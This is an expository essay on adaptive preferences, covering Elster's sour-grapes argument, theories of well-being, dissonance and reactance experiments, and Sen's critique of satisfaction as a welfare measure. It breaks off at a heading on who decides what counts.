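# Adaptive preferences: when people are content with options that have been closed to them

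## What is an adaptive preference?

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because the option she favours is available to her and the alternative is not. Philosophers usually introduce the idea with Aesop's fable about a hungry fox who jumps for some grapes, fails to reach them, and walks off saying they were sour anyway. In Jean de La Fontaine's French version, the fox calls the grapes too green, and La Fontaine ends by asking whether that was not better than complaining.

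The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave adaptive preferences their standard name and made them a problem for political philosophy. In the title chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983), he asked why we should judge whether an arrangement is just by how well it satisfies people's wants, if the arrangement may have shaped those wants. He was criticizing utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangement is the one that produces the most welfare overall, and in particular the versions that measure welfare by how far people get what they want. If a fox is shut out of a vineyard but thinks the grapes are sour, a utilitarian of this kind will find no loss. But the fox thinks they are sour because he is convinced he will never have them, and Elster found it hard to see how that opinion could justify keeping him out.

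Richard Holton, in the preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, draws out a further difficulty in Elster's argument. If people's wants adapted without limit, then whatever a government did would satisfy them, and the instruction to satisfy wants would give the government no guidance at all. (The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a related worry about measuring the lives of very poor people by how satisfied they are.)

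A person's *option set* is everything she can actually do or have. A *foreclosed option* is one that has dropped out of this set and cannot realistically come back. The grapes are missing from the fox's option set but not foreclosed, since the fox could return with a ladder. Growing up speaking a language is foreclosed for everyone if its last speakers died without leaving a record of it. *Lock-in* is foreclosure across a whole society, where nobody can realistically change the main values or institutions any more. A harsh regime that an election or a revolt might still remove is not locked in, however long it has lasted. The difference between a missing option and a foreclosed one matters because the most direct way to learn whether someone has really stopped wanting something is to offer it to her, which is impossible when the option is foreclosed.

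### Three theories of well-being

Whether the fox has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers commonly sort the answers into three families.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. If the fox goes home as cheerful as he would have been after a meal, then by their standard he is no worse off. How he became cheerful matters only insofar as it affects how he will feel later. Elster saw this as a weakness. In an earlier version of the chapter, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), he remarked that someone who has adapted may seem just as satisfied "on the hedonometer", an imaginary instrument for measuring pleasure, as someone whose wants are her own.

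Desire-satisfaction theory is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference as satisfied when its content comes true, even if the person doesn't know it and feels no satisfaction. A father who wants his daughter to be safe abroad gets what he wants if she is safe, even if her letters never arrive. A person can therefore bring her wants and the world into line by changing either one, and the fox changed what it wanted. Some versions of the theory count only the wants a person would have if she were well informed. On those versions, a fox who is wrong about how the grapes taste may still have lost something.

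On an objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. If nourishment is on the list, the fox missed out, whatever he feels or thinks about grapes. The theory handles the fable easily, but applying it to people is harder because its defenders must be ready to tell someone who is content, and who may reject the list, that her life is going worse than she believes.

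### How the process works, according to Elster

Availability can shape a preference in several ways, and Elster reserved the word "adaptive" for one of them. A person wants many things she cannot have, which he thought was very hard to live with. The tension changes her wants so that they fit what is available to her more closely, and her frustration eases. She does not decide on the change and may not notice it. Something like a drive regulates the process, which goes on, in Elster's phrase, "behind my back". He compared it to what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, in which people's attitudes shift to ease the discomfort of a clash between them.

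The fox who calls ripe grapes sour is a slightly awkward example of adaptive preference, as Holton points out, because he has made a mistake about the grapes. He might instead have stopped wanting them, without any false belief, or gone further and formed a desire not to eat them. In that last case, he gets what he wants by going without.

Elster also observed that adaptation usually works by making people think less of what they can't have, whereas someone who adjusts on purpose would try to think more highly of what they can have. In his example, a man in an imperfect marriage may dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down or cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Either response makes him less frustrated, but Elster thought the second left him better off because he would value what he has more highly, rather than just valuing what he lacks less.

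That is plausible as psychology but surprisingly hard to state in the economist's usual terms. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, notes that ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero point. A ranking records only that the wife now stands above the women who refused, whether her husband came to value her more or them less. To tell the two husbands apart, we need to know how much each man values each woman, and we can't learn that from their choices alone.

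Elster's other observation is that adaptation tends to overshoot. People become more modest in their wants than their circumstances require. He tried, tentatively, to turn a related thought into a formal condition on preferences that are a person's own. Let P₁ stand for her strict preferences when she faces one option set and P₂ for her strict preferences when she faces another. Then there should be no pair of options x and y such that

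x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

When the options change, a preference may fade into indifference, or indifference may become a preference, but no preference should reverse. A fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to reverse his ranking of raspberries and strawberries. Elster also gives the example of a free man who would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he comes to rank being a guard first, freedom second and being a prisoner last. If he had only become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with Stoic self-command.

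Mongin doubts that such a condition can be relied on in general. It requires people to rank states they know they cannot reach, and to rank the same list of states before and after the change, though they may not have been able to conceive of some of them beforehand. The first requirement seems harmless when the options are fruit, but it is demanding when they are whole ways of life.

Neither observation is part of the definition. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, reads them as descriptions of how adaptation usually turns out, and thinks it uncharitable to treat them as what Elster meant by the term. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences by the process that forms them, so someone whose wants shrank unnoticed to fit her options exactly, with no overshoot, would still have adapted in his sense.

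### Forming a preference and changing one

The fox in the fable wanted the grapes and then stopped wanting them. Many people whose preferences worry philosophers never went through such a change, because they grew up with limited options and formed their preferences within those limits. Elster spoke of adaptive preference *change* in cases like the fox's and adaptive preference *formation* more generally.

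An adaptive preference may replace an earlier preference or form without one. *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives two examples. In the first, a teenager loves both music and philosophy, but music more, and dreams of being a great composer. She comes to prefer philosophy because she discovers that she has a talent for it but not for composing. She or her friends can remember her old preference. In the second, a lesbian woman in the United Kingdom in 2012, before same-sex couples could marry there, forms a preference for staying unmarried because she cannot marry the person she loves. She may never have wished to marry, so calling her preference adaptive is a claim about what she would have wanted if marriage had been open to her, which is harder to check than a memory.

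Pettigrew's definition is also wider than Elster's. It requires that the person came to have the preference precisely because one option was available and the other was not, whether or not she noticed. The teenager may know why her tastes changed. Colburn, following Elster, defines adaptive preference formation as unconscious. The wider definition has the advantage of leaving open whether anything is wrong with the preference, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

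### Neighbouring cases

Elster uses the example of a man who fails to get a promotion he coveted to distinguish adaptive preferences from two responses that are easily confused with them. The man may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability. This is wishful thinking, since he has misjudged the situation but his preferences haven't changed. If he concludes that the top job was not worth having, his preferences have adapted. He may instead rearrange his life to enjoy the leisure that his humbler job leaves him. Elster called this *character planning*, the deliberate reshaping of one's own preferences to fit one's circumstances.

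Stoic and Buddhist teachers recommended character planning, and Elster regarded it as compatible with a person's autonomy. The planner sees that he is frustrated, understands why, and acts on a second-order desire, that is, a desire about which desires to have. He can also choose where to stop. Elster believed that happiness requires some wants that run a little ahead of one's means, so a sensible planner would leave himself a few, where adaptation tends to cut them all down. (Colburn, among others, denies that Elster ever found a principled line between the two processes.)

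The disappointed man might respond in two further ways. In the first, he is as cheerful a couple of years later as he was before he applied, but he would still take the job tomorrow if somebody offered it. This is *hedonic adaptation*, the return of felt happiness towards its earlier level after a change, whether or not wants have changed. In the second, he has stopped applying and no longer talks about the job, but he wants it as much as ever. This is *resignation*. Elster used that word for adaptive preference change, but here it means that the person still has the want and has only given up acting on it. If an employer asked the man how satisfied he was with his career, he might give the same answer in all of these cases.

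Resignation can turn into adaptation over time. Pettigrew imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prides himself on solving his problems without help. He cannot stop the street attacks and police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins an activist group and keeps reminding himself that he has no other route to a better life. At this stage he is resigned, because he would end the oppression single-handed if he could. Years later, the shared work has become part of what gives his life meaning, and he would rather win alongside his allies even if he could win alone. His preference has now adapted, although his conduct may have looked much the same throughout.

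*Learning* also changes what people want after their circumstances change. Elster took up Sen's remark that farm labourers who are reluctant to move to the city would not necessarily go on disliking it. Suppose a labourer moves and comes to prefer city life. He may have discovered what it has to offer, or he may simply have got used to it. Elster's rough test was to imagine sending him back to the farm. If the move alone would restore his old preferences, he had adapted rather than learned. The test is only rough because changes other than learning, such as addiction, can also be irreversible. Someone who has learned from living both lives can advise a planner on which is better, whereas the preferences of someone who comes to favour wherever he lives don't help the planner choose.

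In *precommitment*, people restrict their options because of a preference they already have, which reverses the direction of cause and effect in adaptation. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he wanted to hear the Sirens and survive. Real cases mix the two. Elster observed that some people marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim, and then risk staying fond of each other because leaving is hard. Others refuse to marry so that they can be sure their love does not come from having no way out. Mongin adds the example of a soldier who asks for a posting to the front. He has restricted his own options, and if he did it in the hope that combat would make him braver, he was also using adaptation for character planning.

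The same question of which came first arises with political obedience. Elster drew on the historian Paul Veyne's study of classical antiquity, in which subjects glorify the rulers they cannot escape. Elster argued that the subjects submitted first and glorified their rulers afterwards, so the glorification does not show that they wished to submit. He also doubted that the rulers had planted these attitudes. Rulers benefit from having contented subjects, but in his view that does not explain the contentment. He thought subjects adapt because constant frustration would be intolerable to them. If he is right, adaptive preferences can serve an unjust order without anybody having designed them to.

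Finally, some people want a thing because they cannot have it. Elster called such preferences *counteradaptive* and gave the example of a person who prefers London when in Paris and Paris when in London. Mongin objects that this traveller is not quite the opposite of the fox. The fox's attitude depends on what he can get, while the traveller's depends only on where he is, since he can leave either city whenever he likes. The proverb about the grass on the other side of the fence is a better example.

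Elster thought counteradaptive preferences were less troubling for ethics than adaptive ones. He borrowed an example from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in which a person obsessed with novelty is ruined by a series of exchanges, each of which looks like an improvement given the preferences the previous one produced. Curing him of the obsession would make him both freer and better off. Releasing someone from an adaptive preference may make her freer but more miserable, because she now wants what she still cannot have.

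### Bovens's alternative

Elster distinguished sour grapes from character planning by how the preference was formed, which outsiders seldom know and the person herself may not know either. In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) looked instead at the preferences a person ends up with. He argued that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves her with a coherent set of preferences.

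The argument depends on distinguishing particular options from the kinds they belong to. As Colburn summarises it, someone with sour grapes changes her ranking of particular options without rethinking what makes options of that kind desirable, whereas a character planner can also revise the reasons behind the ranking. Suppose a woman with a long daily commute prefers a fuel-efficient car to one with an elegant interior, then finds that she cannot buy the efficient one. If she now says the elegant car is better, while still believing that low fuel consumption matters most for a driver like her, her ranking contradicts her reasons. If she instead comes to care about interiors because she will spend ten hours a week inside one, her new ranking is consistent with her reasons.

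But her reasons might also shift without her noticing, so that they fit her preferences again. A fox who lost his taste for all sweet fruit would have consistent preferences, even though he lost it because he could not reach the grapes. According to Colburn, the philosopher David Zimmerman complained that Bovens overlooks important variants of adaptation because he focuses on the content of preferences.

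Eftekhari (2020), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, builds on Bovens and tries to close this gap with a similar example of a car buyer. The buyer ranked fuel economy above elegance because of her commute. The economical car is now unavailable, but her commute is as long as it was, so nothing has happened that affects how much fuel economy should matter to her. The car's unavailability is the wrong sort of reason for her to change her mind about what makes a car good. It can still be a good reason to buy the other one, since a sensible person weighs feasibility, among other things, in reaching an overall judgement. This seems a real improvement on a bare test of coherence, but it loses part of what made Bovens's proposal attractive, because applying it requires knowing why her reasons changed, which is again a question about history.

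### A changed preference or a reluctant choice

A person can settle for the other car without any change in what they like. Pettigrew gives a more serious example, in which a gay man grows up in a deeply religious community that abhors his sexuality. He comes to prefer romantic relationships with women to relationships with men because relationships with men are unavailable to him, which makes his preference adaptive.

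In a variant of this case, the man prefers a relationship with a woman and a place in his community to a relationship with a man and expulsion. Pettigrew does not count this as an adaptive preference, because the man has only weighed two things he values against each other. He may still find a relationship with a man far more appealing, but value his community more. His preference would be adaptive only if he favoured the relationship with a woman regardless of its effect on his standing in the community.

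Both men might marry women, stay, and defend the decision if anyone asked. A desire-satisfaction theorist can easily explain what the second man is missing, because he has a desire that his community frustrates every day. The first man has no such desire. Watching their choices won't reveal which man is which, as long as the community penalizes the same relationship equally for both. They would respond differently if offered a life with a man and a welcome at home, but nobody in the community is going to make that offer.

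## What do experiments show about coming to like what cannot be changed?

The community in Pettigrew's example will never make its offer, but psychologists can make similar offers if the stakes are small. They can give people an option, take it away or threaten to, and ask what they think of it before and after. Many of these experiments test Festinger's 1957 theory of *cognitive dissonance*, to which Elster compared the process behind sour grapes. People can also feel the discomfort the theory describes when they act against their own attitudes, and changing the attitude is often the easiest way to relieve that discomfort.

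### Liking what one has chosen

Psychologists often cite an experiment that Jack Brehm published in 1956 as the first test of cognitive dissonance theory. In the usual version of his *free-choice* design, people rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank the whole set again. The rejected item's good points and the chosen item's flaws both conflict with the choice, so the theory predicts that the chosen item will rise in the second ranking and the rejected one will fall. Researchers call the sum of these two changes the *spread*, and for fifty years they reliably found one.

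In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that this design would produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed. Rankings are only a rough guide to what people like. If a woman ranks one art print seventh and another ninth, and then chooses the ninth, her ranking probably exaggerated how much she preferred the seventh. She will probably rank the ninth higher next time, but her choice may only have revealed what she already liked rather than changed it.

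Suppose 100 people rank print X seventh and print Y ninth. Then 75 of them choose X and 25 choose Y, and all 100 rank the prints again. Their tastes stay fixed, and X's average lead is still two places. The people who chose X tend to be those who really like it more, so X does better in their second ranking than in the others'.

| | X's lead, first ranking | X's average lead, second ranking | Measured spread |
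|---|---|---|---|
| 75 who choose X | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 25 who choose Y | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| All 100 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Spread counts any movement towards the print a person chose. Among the 75, the chosen print gained one place on its rival. Among the 25, it went from two places behind to one place ahead, a gain of three. The average is (75 × 1 + 25 × 3) / 100 = 1.5 places, although nobody's tastes have changed. Brehm and many later researchers compared choosers with a control group who never chose, and left out choosers who had gone against their own ranking. This doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining 75 would still show a spread of one place, while an unfiltered control group would show none.

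The same mistake can arise without any rankings. In a study by Egan, Santos and Bloom, four-year-olds who seemed to like three stickers equally chose one (A) over a second (B), and then chose between B and the third (C). They took B only 37% of the time, against 53% for children who had made no first choice. This apparent sour grapes effect could come from small but perfectly stable preferences. Of the six possible orders of preference, only ABC, ACB and CAB fit a first choice of A over B, and B beats C in only one of them. Children with such preferences would therefore take B about a third of the time.

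Chen and Risen then had 80 people at the University of Chicago rank fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints after the first ranking, and half after the second, when the choice could no longer affect either ranking. Even so, the print that the second group later chose rose 1.75 places relative to the other, compared with 2.20 in the first group, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 100 people knew for certain that they would receive the print they chose. The chosen print rose 0.94 places relative to the other among those who chose after both rankings and 1.94 among those who chose between them, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). About half of the change that an older study would have reported as an effect of choosing was therefore present before anyone chose.

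Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem behind the objection is false as Chen and Risen stated it, although part of it can be saved. The experiments with the delayed choice don't depend on the theorem, so the older studies remain in doubt. But Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that corrected for the problem, with 2,191 participants, and still found an average effect of d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.40 is an ordinary size for an effect in social psychology. Johansson and colleagues (2013) had people choose between photographs of faces, then gave them the one they had rejected as though they had picked it. When people saw the same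 pairs again, they chose the initially rejected faces more often and rated them as more attractive. Hidden preferences cannot explain this shift, because people had originally chosen the other face.

### Going along with something one dislikes

People in free-choice experiments lose an item because they turned it down, which the fox did not do. *Induced-compliance* experiments come a little closer to the fox's position, because people in them do something they would not have done unprompted. Typically, students write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose. The researchers remind some of them that they may refuse and simply instruct the others to write. Many dissonance theorists came to think that only the students who felt free to refuse would change their minds, since the others could attribute the essay to the instruction.

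This version of the theory fits adaptive preferences rather badly, because people whose options have been closed off usually had no say in it. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a much larger test of it than any before. Laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, of whom 3,822 entered the main analysis. In nearly all the laboratories, the unwelcome policy was a rise in tuition fees. On a nine-point scale of support for the policy, students who had felt free to refuse averaged 2.60 and those who had been instructed averaged 2.66 (d = −0.03). Students who wrote about something neutral averaged 2.14, clearly lower than the first group's average (d = 0.26). The 1983 experiment that served as the model had 30 participants and an effect of d = 2.40.

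Critics replied that the instructed students had not felt very constrained. These students rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, near the middle of the scale, against 6.50 for the others. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered that the instructed group had felt even freer in nine earlier studies, yet the researchers had still reported support for the theory. They also listed about a hundred earlier experiments, most with fewer than 25 people per condition. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer had changed their minds more. Sleegers and colleagues pointed out that this is only a correlation. Students with strong views may have felt less free to argue against them and also been less likely to change them.

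Felt freedom therefore seems to matter less than the textbooks claimed, which slightly strengthens the case for explaining adaptation to closed options by dissonance. But it is no longer clear that dissonance caused the change in attitudes. Students who had spent five minutes thinking up arguments for higher fees may have found some of them persuasive. They did report feeling more conflicted than the neutral group (d = 0.58), but among those who were free to refuse, the more conflicted students ended up liking the policy less. Perhaps the discomfort did not drive the change, or perhaps students who had changed their minds no longer recalled much discomfort when they filled in the questionnaire. Elster's account of sour grapes requires a drive to reduce tension, and these experiments offer it only weak support.

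### Outcomes that become more likely

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, removed personal responsibility from the experiment. They drew partly on system justification theory, which holds that people tend to defend existing social arrangements, even ones they did not choose and do not gain from. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they approached 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university. Each person read one of five expert forecasts, ranging from a comfortable win for Al Gore to a comfortable win for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

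Republicans and Democrats rated each candidate, even the one they opposed, more highly when he seemed more likely to win, though the trend in Democrats' ratings of Bush was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). People who backed neither party showed no trend in their ratings of Gore or Bush.

An election forecast also reveals what other voters think, so people who read one might have been following the crowd. In the second experiment, 203 Stanford students instead read the university trustees' estimate of how likely a change in tuition fees was: 20%, 50% or 80%. The change was a rise or a cut, and either very large or small. Students found a large cut less desirable when it was unlikely, and a large rise less undesirable when it was likely. Kay and colleagues call the second response "sweet lemon". Likelihood had no effect on ratings of small changes. Kay and colleagues remark that people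 have no need to run down something they don't care about.

Still, students always preferred a cut in fees to a rise. A student can mind a fee increase less because it is probably coming, without preferring to pay more. Much of what psychologists call rationalization is this kind of weakened dislike. To have an adaptive preference, a person must favour what she can get over what she can't.

### Restrictions that are certain, and restrictions that are not

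People don't always come to like what they cannot change. In the 1960s, Brehm developed a second theory, *reactance*, according to which people who lose a freedom, or expect to lose it, want it more and try to get it back. In one early experiment, people found a record more desirable after learning that they could not have it as a gift. This response is close to what Elster called a counteradaptive preference.

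Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that both theories are right about different cases, with people accepting a restriction when it is settled and resisting it when it might fail. They told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group read only this. A second also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely take effect. A third read that the change would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, as they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told that the change was certain viewed lower limits more favourably (standardized coefficient β = 0.26, p = 0.04), and students told that it depended on a vote viewed them less favourably (β = −0.18, p = 0.06). The pattern came entirely from students who often drove in the city, for whom the coefficients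 were 0.41 and −0.40.

The students might have inferred that a law nobody opposed was a good law, so Laurin and colleagues ran a second experiment to rule this out. They had 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, which was planned for the United States in half the cases and for India in the other half. Both versions gave the same information about what officials thought, but the Indian ban would not affect the reader. Americans who expected a certain ban at home attached less importance to using a phone at the wheel than those who read about a certain ban in India. When the ban at home was uncertain, readers attached more importance to using a phone. A very small chance that officials would reject the ban provoked about as much resistance as a reasonable chance.

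That last result seems to conflict with the tuition experiment, in which attitudes improved step by step as the odds rose from 20% to 80%. The eight groups in the phone experiment had only about 32 people each, too few to detect a gradual change. The tuition experiment lacked a group that read no estimate, so the students may have been resisting a large rise at every level of likelihood, but less as it became likelier. A fee rise also costs people money without forbidding them anything, and reactance is a response to lost freedom. These differences could explain the conflicting results, but researchers would need larger samples to show that they do.

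In *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory*, Rosenberg and Siegel (2018) describe reactance as a response to freedoms that something "threatens or eliminates", so by their account removing an option completely should also arouse it. Laurin and colleagues suggest that some restrictions, even when they are certain, would be too sudden or too abhorrent for people to rationalize. They imagine the US government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on.

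A restriction can be certain months before it takes effect. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) reported three field studies, one of them preregistered, that compared people's attitudes shortly before and shortly after such a change. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably once it was in force, and Ontarians did the same with a smoking ban. People had already been adjusting to the change they expected, and they adjusted further when it took effect. They had little time to experience the new rules before their attitudes shifted, so the shift is harder to explain as a result of that experience.

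Some changes have this effect more strongly than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, but that the Court's later decision to legalize same-sex marriage moved opinion less. Settled law can still change, as it did when the Court overturned *Roe* in 2022.

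### Final choices and failed attempts

In 1759, Adam Smith wrote that people sooner or later "accommodate themselves to whatever becomes their permanent situation". Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, quote him to support their view that people first try to change what they dislike, and start to see it more favorably only when they cannot. They tested the idea on 64 Harvard students who had signed up for a photography course. Each student took pictures of things that mattered to them at Harvard, printed two, and gave one up, supposedly for an archive in England. Some could swap the prints over the next few days, while the rest knew their choice was final.

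The students who could still swap the print they had kept liked it less than those who could not. Other students, who only predicted how they would feel, did not expect the chance to swap to make any difference. In a later experiment with art posters, most people wanted the chance to change their minds, even though having it tended to make people less satisfied. It is not obvious whether to trust what people want beforehand or how content they are afterwards.

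Students who could not swap their prints may not have grown any fonder of them. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that a buyer who can return a car keeps looking for faults in it, while a committed owner attends to its good points. If fault-finding explains the result, the chance to swap lowered satisfaction, and being unable to swap had no effect on it. A comparison of only two groups can't show whether this happened. There is also the difficulty that Mongin raises about the two husbands, since the main scale measured only how much students preferred the print they kept to the one they lost, not whether they thought better of the first or worse of the second.

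The experiments closest to the fable concern failure. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) reports that Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent ran six of them with 1,304 people. The researchers told randomly chosen participants that they had done badly in a practice round of a cognitive test, or in their academic work, and told others that they had done well. Those who heard that they had done badly played down the value of future success, as the fox did with the grapes. Sjåstad acknowledges in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* that failure might equally have made success look more attractive. Like the fox, though, the participants who heard that they had done badly could still try again, even if they had reason to think success was less likely.

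### How much of this is permanence?

Laurin and colleagues define an absolute restriction as complete, certain and permanent, but they told participants only that a law would definitely come into effect. Because a government can later raise a speed limit, their result shows that people respond to certainty, not necessarily to permanence. The field studies show that people also respond to whether a rule is in force. Only Gilbert and Ebert compared a reversible choice with an irreversible one, and that choice concerned a photograph.

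This is weak evidence for Smith's law. It is reasonable to believe that people stop weighing something up once it is settled and come to view it somewhat more favourably, at least if what they are left with is tolerable. The experiments don't establish that permanence has more effect than certainty. If permanence works mainly by stopping people from comparing what they have with what might have been, anything else that stops the comparison should work just as well. Never hearing about the alternative would be one example, and people who have never heard of an option can also hardly resist losing it.

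Better experiments could add only so much, because no ethics committee would let a researcher permanently deprive people of something that matters, such as schooling or the chance to marry. Gilbert and Ebert followed their students for nine days. Over thirty years, acceptance might deepen as people build their lives around what they have, or it might give way to regret, and we can't judge from a nine-day study which is more likely. The participants also knew what they were losing and had formed their tastes before the experiment began. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, than about people who form their preferences when an option is already closed.

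Members of a society also influence one another in ways that separate participants in an experiment do not. A student who read about a new speed limit could go home and complain to friends who remembered the old one. When a whole society loses an option, each person's friends are adapting at the same time, and after two generations nobody remembers having it. This mutual influence could make acceptance far stronger than any laboratory effect, but it could also sustain resentment. Laurin and colleagues recognized this when they suggested that the fall of one Arab government in 2011 had made people elsewhere see their own rulers as less permanent.

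Some researchers have reported that people who define themselves mainly through their relationships rationalize their choices less than people who see themselves as independent. Most of that work relied on free-choice experiments, so the doubts about those experiments apply to it too. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a plan to look for such differences in the data that Vaidis and colleagues collected, using 18 of the countries.

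Nearly all of these studies measure acceptance with a rating scale, and a resigned person might give the same rating as one who has adapted. A test like Elster's with the farm labourer would help tell them apart. Researchers could see who picks up the phone if the ban were lifted after a year.

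## Why did Sen and Nussbaum reject satisfaction as the measure of a good life?

Rating scales can't separate adaptation from resignation, which is a nuisance for psychologists but a more serious problem for a government that uses such ratings to find out who is badly off. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) imagined a person who is poor, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with her lot. If only happiness counts, she is doing well, and Sen found that impossible to believe.

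Sen accepted that happiness is valuable but denied that it is the only thing that is. A hedonist could reply that if hunger and illness have really stopped troubling a deprived person, something good has happened to her, however sad its cause. This example won't persuade anyone who accepts that reply. But Sen also argued that being happy is not a way of judging anything. A person can say without contradiction that she still values something she has learned to be happy without, so we can't infer from her happiness how well she thinks her life is going.

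Economists can easily overlook this because they use "utility" to mean both how satisfied people are and how they rank their options. Suppose a woman loses her farm and has to work on someone else's. The table gives her satisfaction with each way of life, out of ten, before the loss and some years later.

| | Owning a farm | Working on someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 6 | 2 |
| Some years later | 9 | 7 |

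The woman's satisfaction was 6 when she owned the farm and is 7 now, so a happiness survey would record an improvement. But at both times she ranks owning a farm higher, and by that ranking she is worse off. (Sen's own example is the reverse, in which someone has better goods but gets less satisfaction from any given bundle.) The woman has no adaptive preference, since she would still take the farm back, so hedonic adaptation alone is enough to hide her loss from the survey.

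### Learning to want less

Asking people what they want, rather than how they feel, deals with the case of the woman who lost her farm, but it doesn't help when people's wants have shrunk too. Sen argued that people whom society has treated badly often lack the courage to want things that luckier people want with easy confidence. His examples include slaves, the destitute and subdued housewives, who may get most of what they want only because they want so little.

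The distortion is worst when we compare people. Imagine that one woman wants only two meals a day and a dry roof, and gets both, while another wants ten things, including a university place for her daughter, and gets six. Measured by the share of desires fulfilled, the first woman is better off, so a government using this measure would help the second woman first. Weighing desires by their strength doesn't solve the problem if, as Sen thought, hardship weakens desires as well as narrowing them.

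Sen's explanation differs slightly from Elster's, in which the fox comes to think less of the grapes. According to Sen, poor people who stop wanting something may value it as much as ever and have only lost hope of getting it. They might still rank it highly on what he called "serious and fearless reflection". This lets him answer the utilitarian complaint that it is paternalistic to consider anything beyond people's own utility. He is appealing to their own judgement, which he thinks their desires express badly, and in his view only someone who rejects that judgement is being paternalistic.

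The answer assumes that lasting hardship makes people want less, for which surveys give mixed support. It also assumes that hardship leaves people's judgement of what is valuable mostly intact. If hardship damages that judgement, fearless reflection won't show them what they are missing.

### Functionings and capabilities

Sen also rejected possessions as the measure of a good life. If one poor man earns and eats more than another, but is more undernourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, it would be odd to say that he has the higher standard of living. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) gives the example of two people with identical bicycles, one of whom has a disability and cannot ride. If the disabled person has come to terms with this and is content, the two may be equal in both possessions and happiness, but one of them still can't get about.

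What differs is what each can do. Sen called the things a person is or does, such as being well fed or moving around freely, her *functionings*. A *capability* is her real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not she uses it. He wrote the connection between goods and functionings as

b = f(c(x)).

Here x is the bundle of goods a person has, and c(x) lists the useful characteristics of those goods, such as the calories in rice or the transport a bicycle can provide. The function f describes how she uses those characteristics, given her body, skills and surroundings. The result, b, is her bundle of functionings. Her *capability set*, Q, contains every b she could reach by choosing different goods or using them differently. Being happy can be one of the functionings in b, but it is not the measure of the others.

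Sen's best-known illustration compares two people who are going without food. One is fasting for religious reasons, and the other is too poor to eat. Assume that they are equally undernourished. As far as food goes, their b is the same, but their capability sets differ:

Q (fasting) = {nourished, undernourished}

Q (starving) = {undernourished}

Suppose, going beyond Sen's example, that the poor woman comes to see her hunger as a spiritual discipline and no longer wants to eat more. A desire-satisfaction theorist who takes her wants as they are can no longer distinguish her from the person who fasts, because both want to go without food and both do. But her capability set has not changed, which is the main attraction of the capability approach for anyone worried about adaptation.

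Sen also suggested describing functionings more richly, so that going hungry when food is available is a different functioning from going hungry when it is not. The poor woman is not fasting, even if she says she is, because she could not have eaten. In standard consumer theory, a person is no worse off if she loses only options she would not have chosen. Sen thought it reasonable to see some loss in this case too.

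The value of a capability set, the range of lives open to a person, depends on how good those lives are, not just on how many there are. If life x is better than y, and y is better than z, Sen ranks {x, z} above {y, z} and {x} above {y}, although the sets in each pair are the same size. He connects this ranking to whether the person would choose x or y. The ranking then depends on her choice, and a person with adapted preferences may choose y. We can describe which lives are open to her without knowing how she feels about them, but someone still has to judge which lives are good.

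Few people will disagree about the most basic functionings. Sen looked at illness, nourishment and death to find out whether Indian families and institutions favoured men. Women and girls had higher death rates than men and boys at most ages below 35, they used medical services less, and rural girls showed more signs of undernourishment than boys, sometimes boys in the same family. Sen could measure all of this without knowing how contented any of them were. He also compared countries this way. South Africa's income per head in 1984 was more than six times Sri Lanka's, but its life expectancy was 54 years, compared with 70 in Sri Lanka.

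### Who decides what counts?

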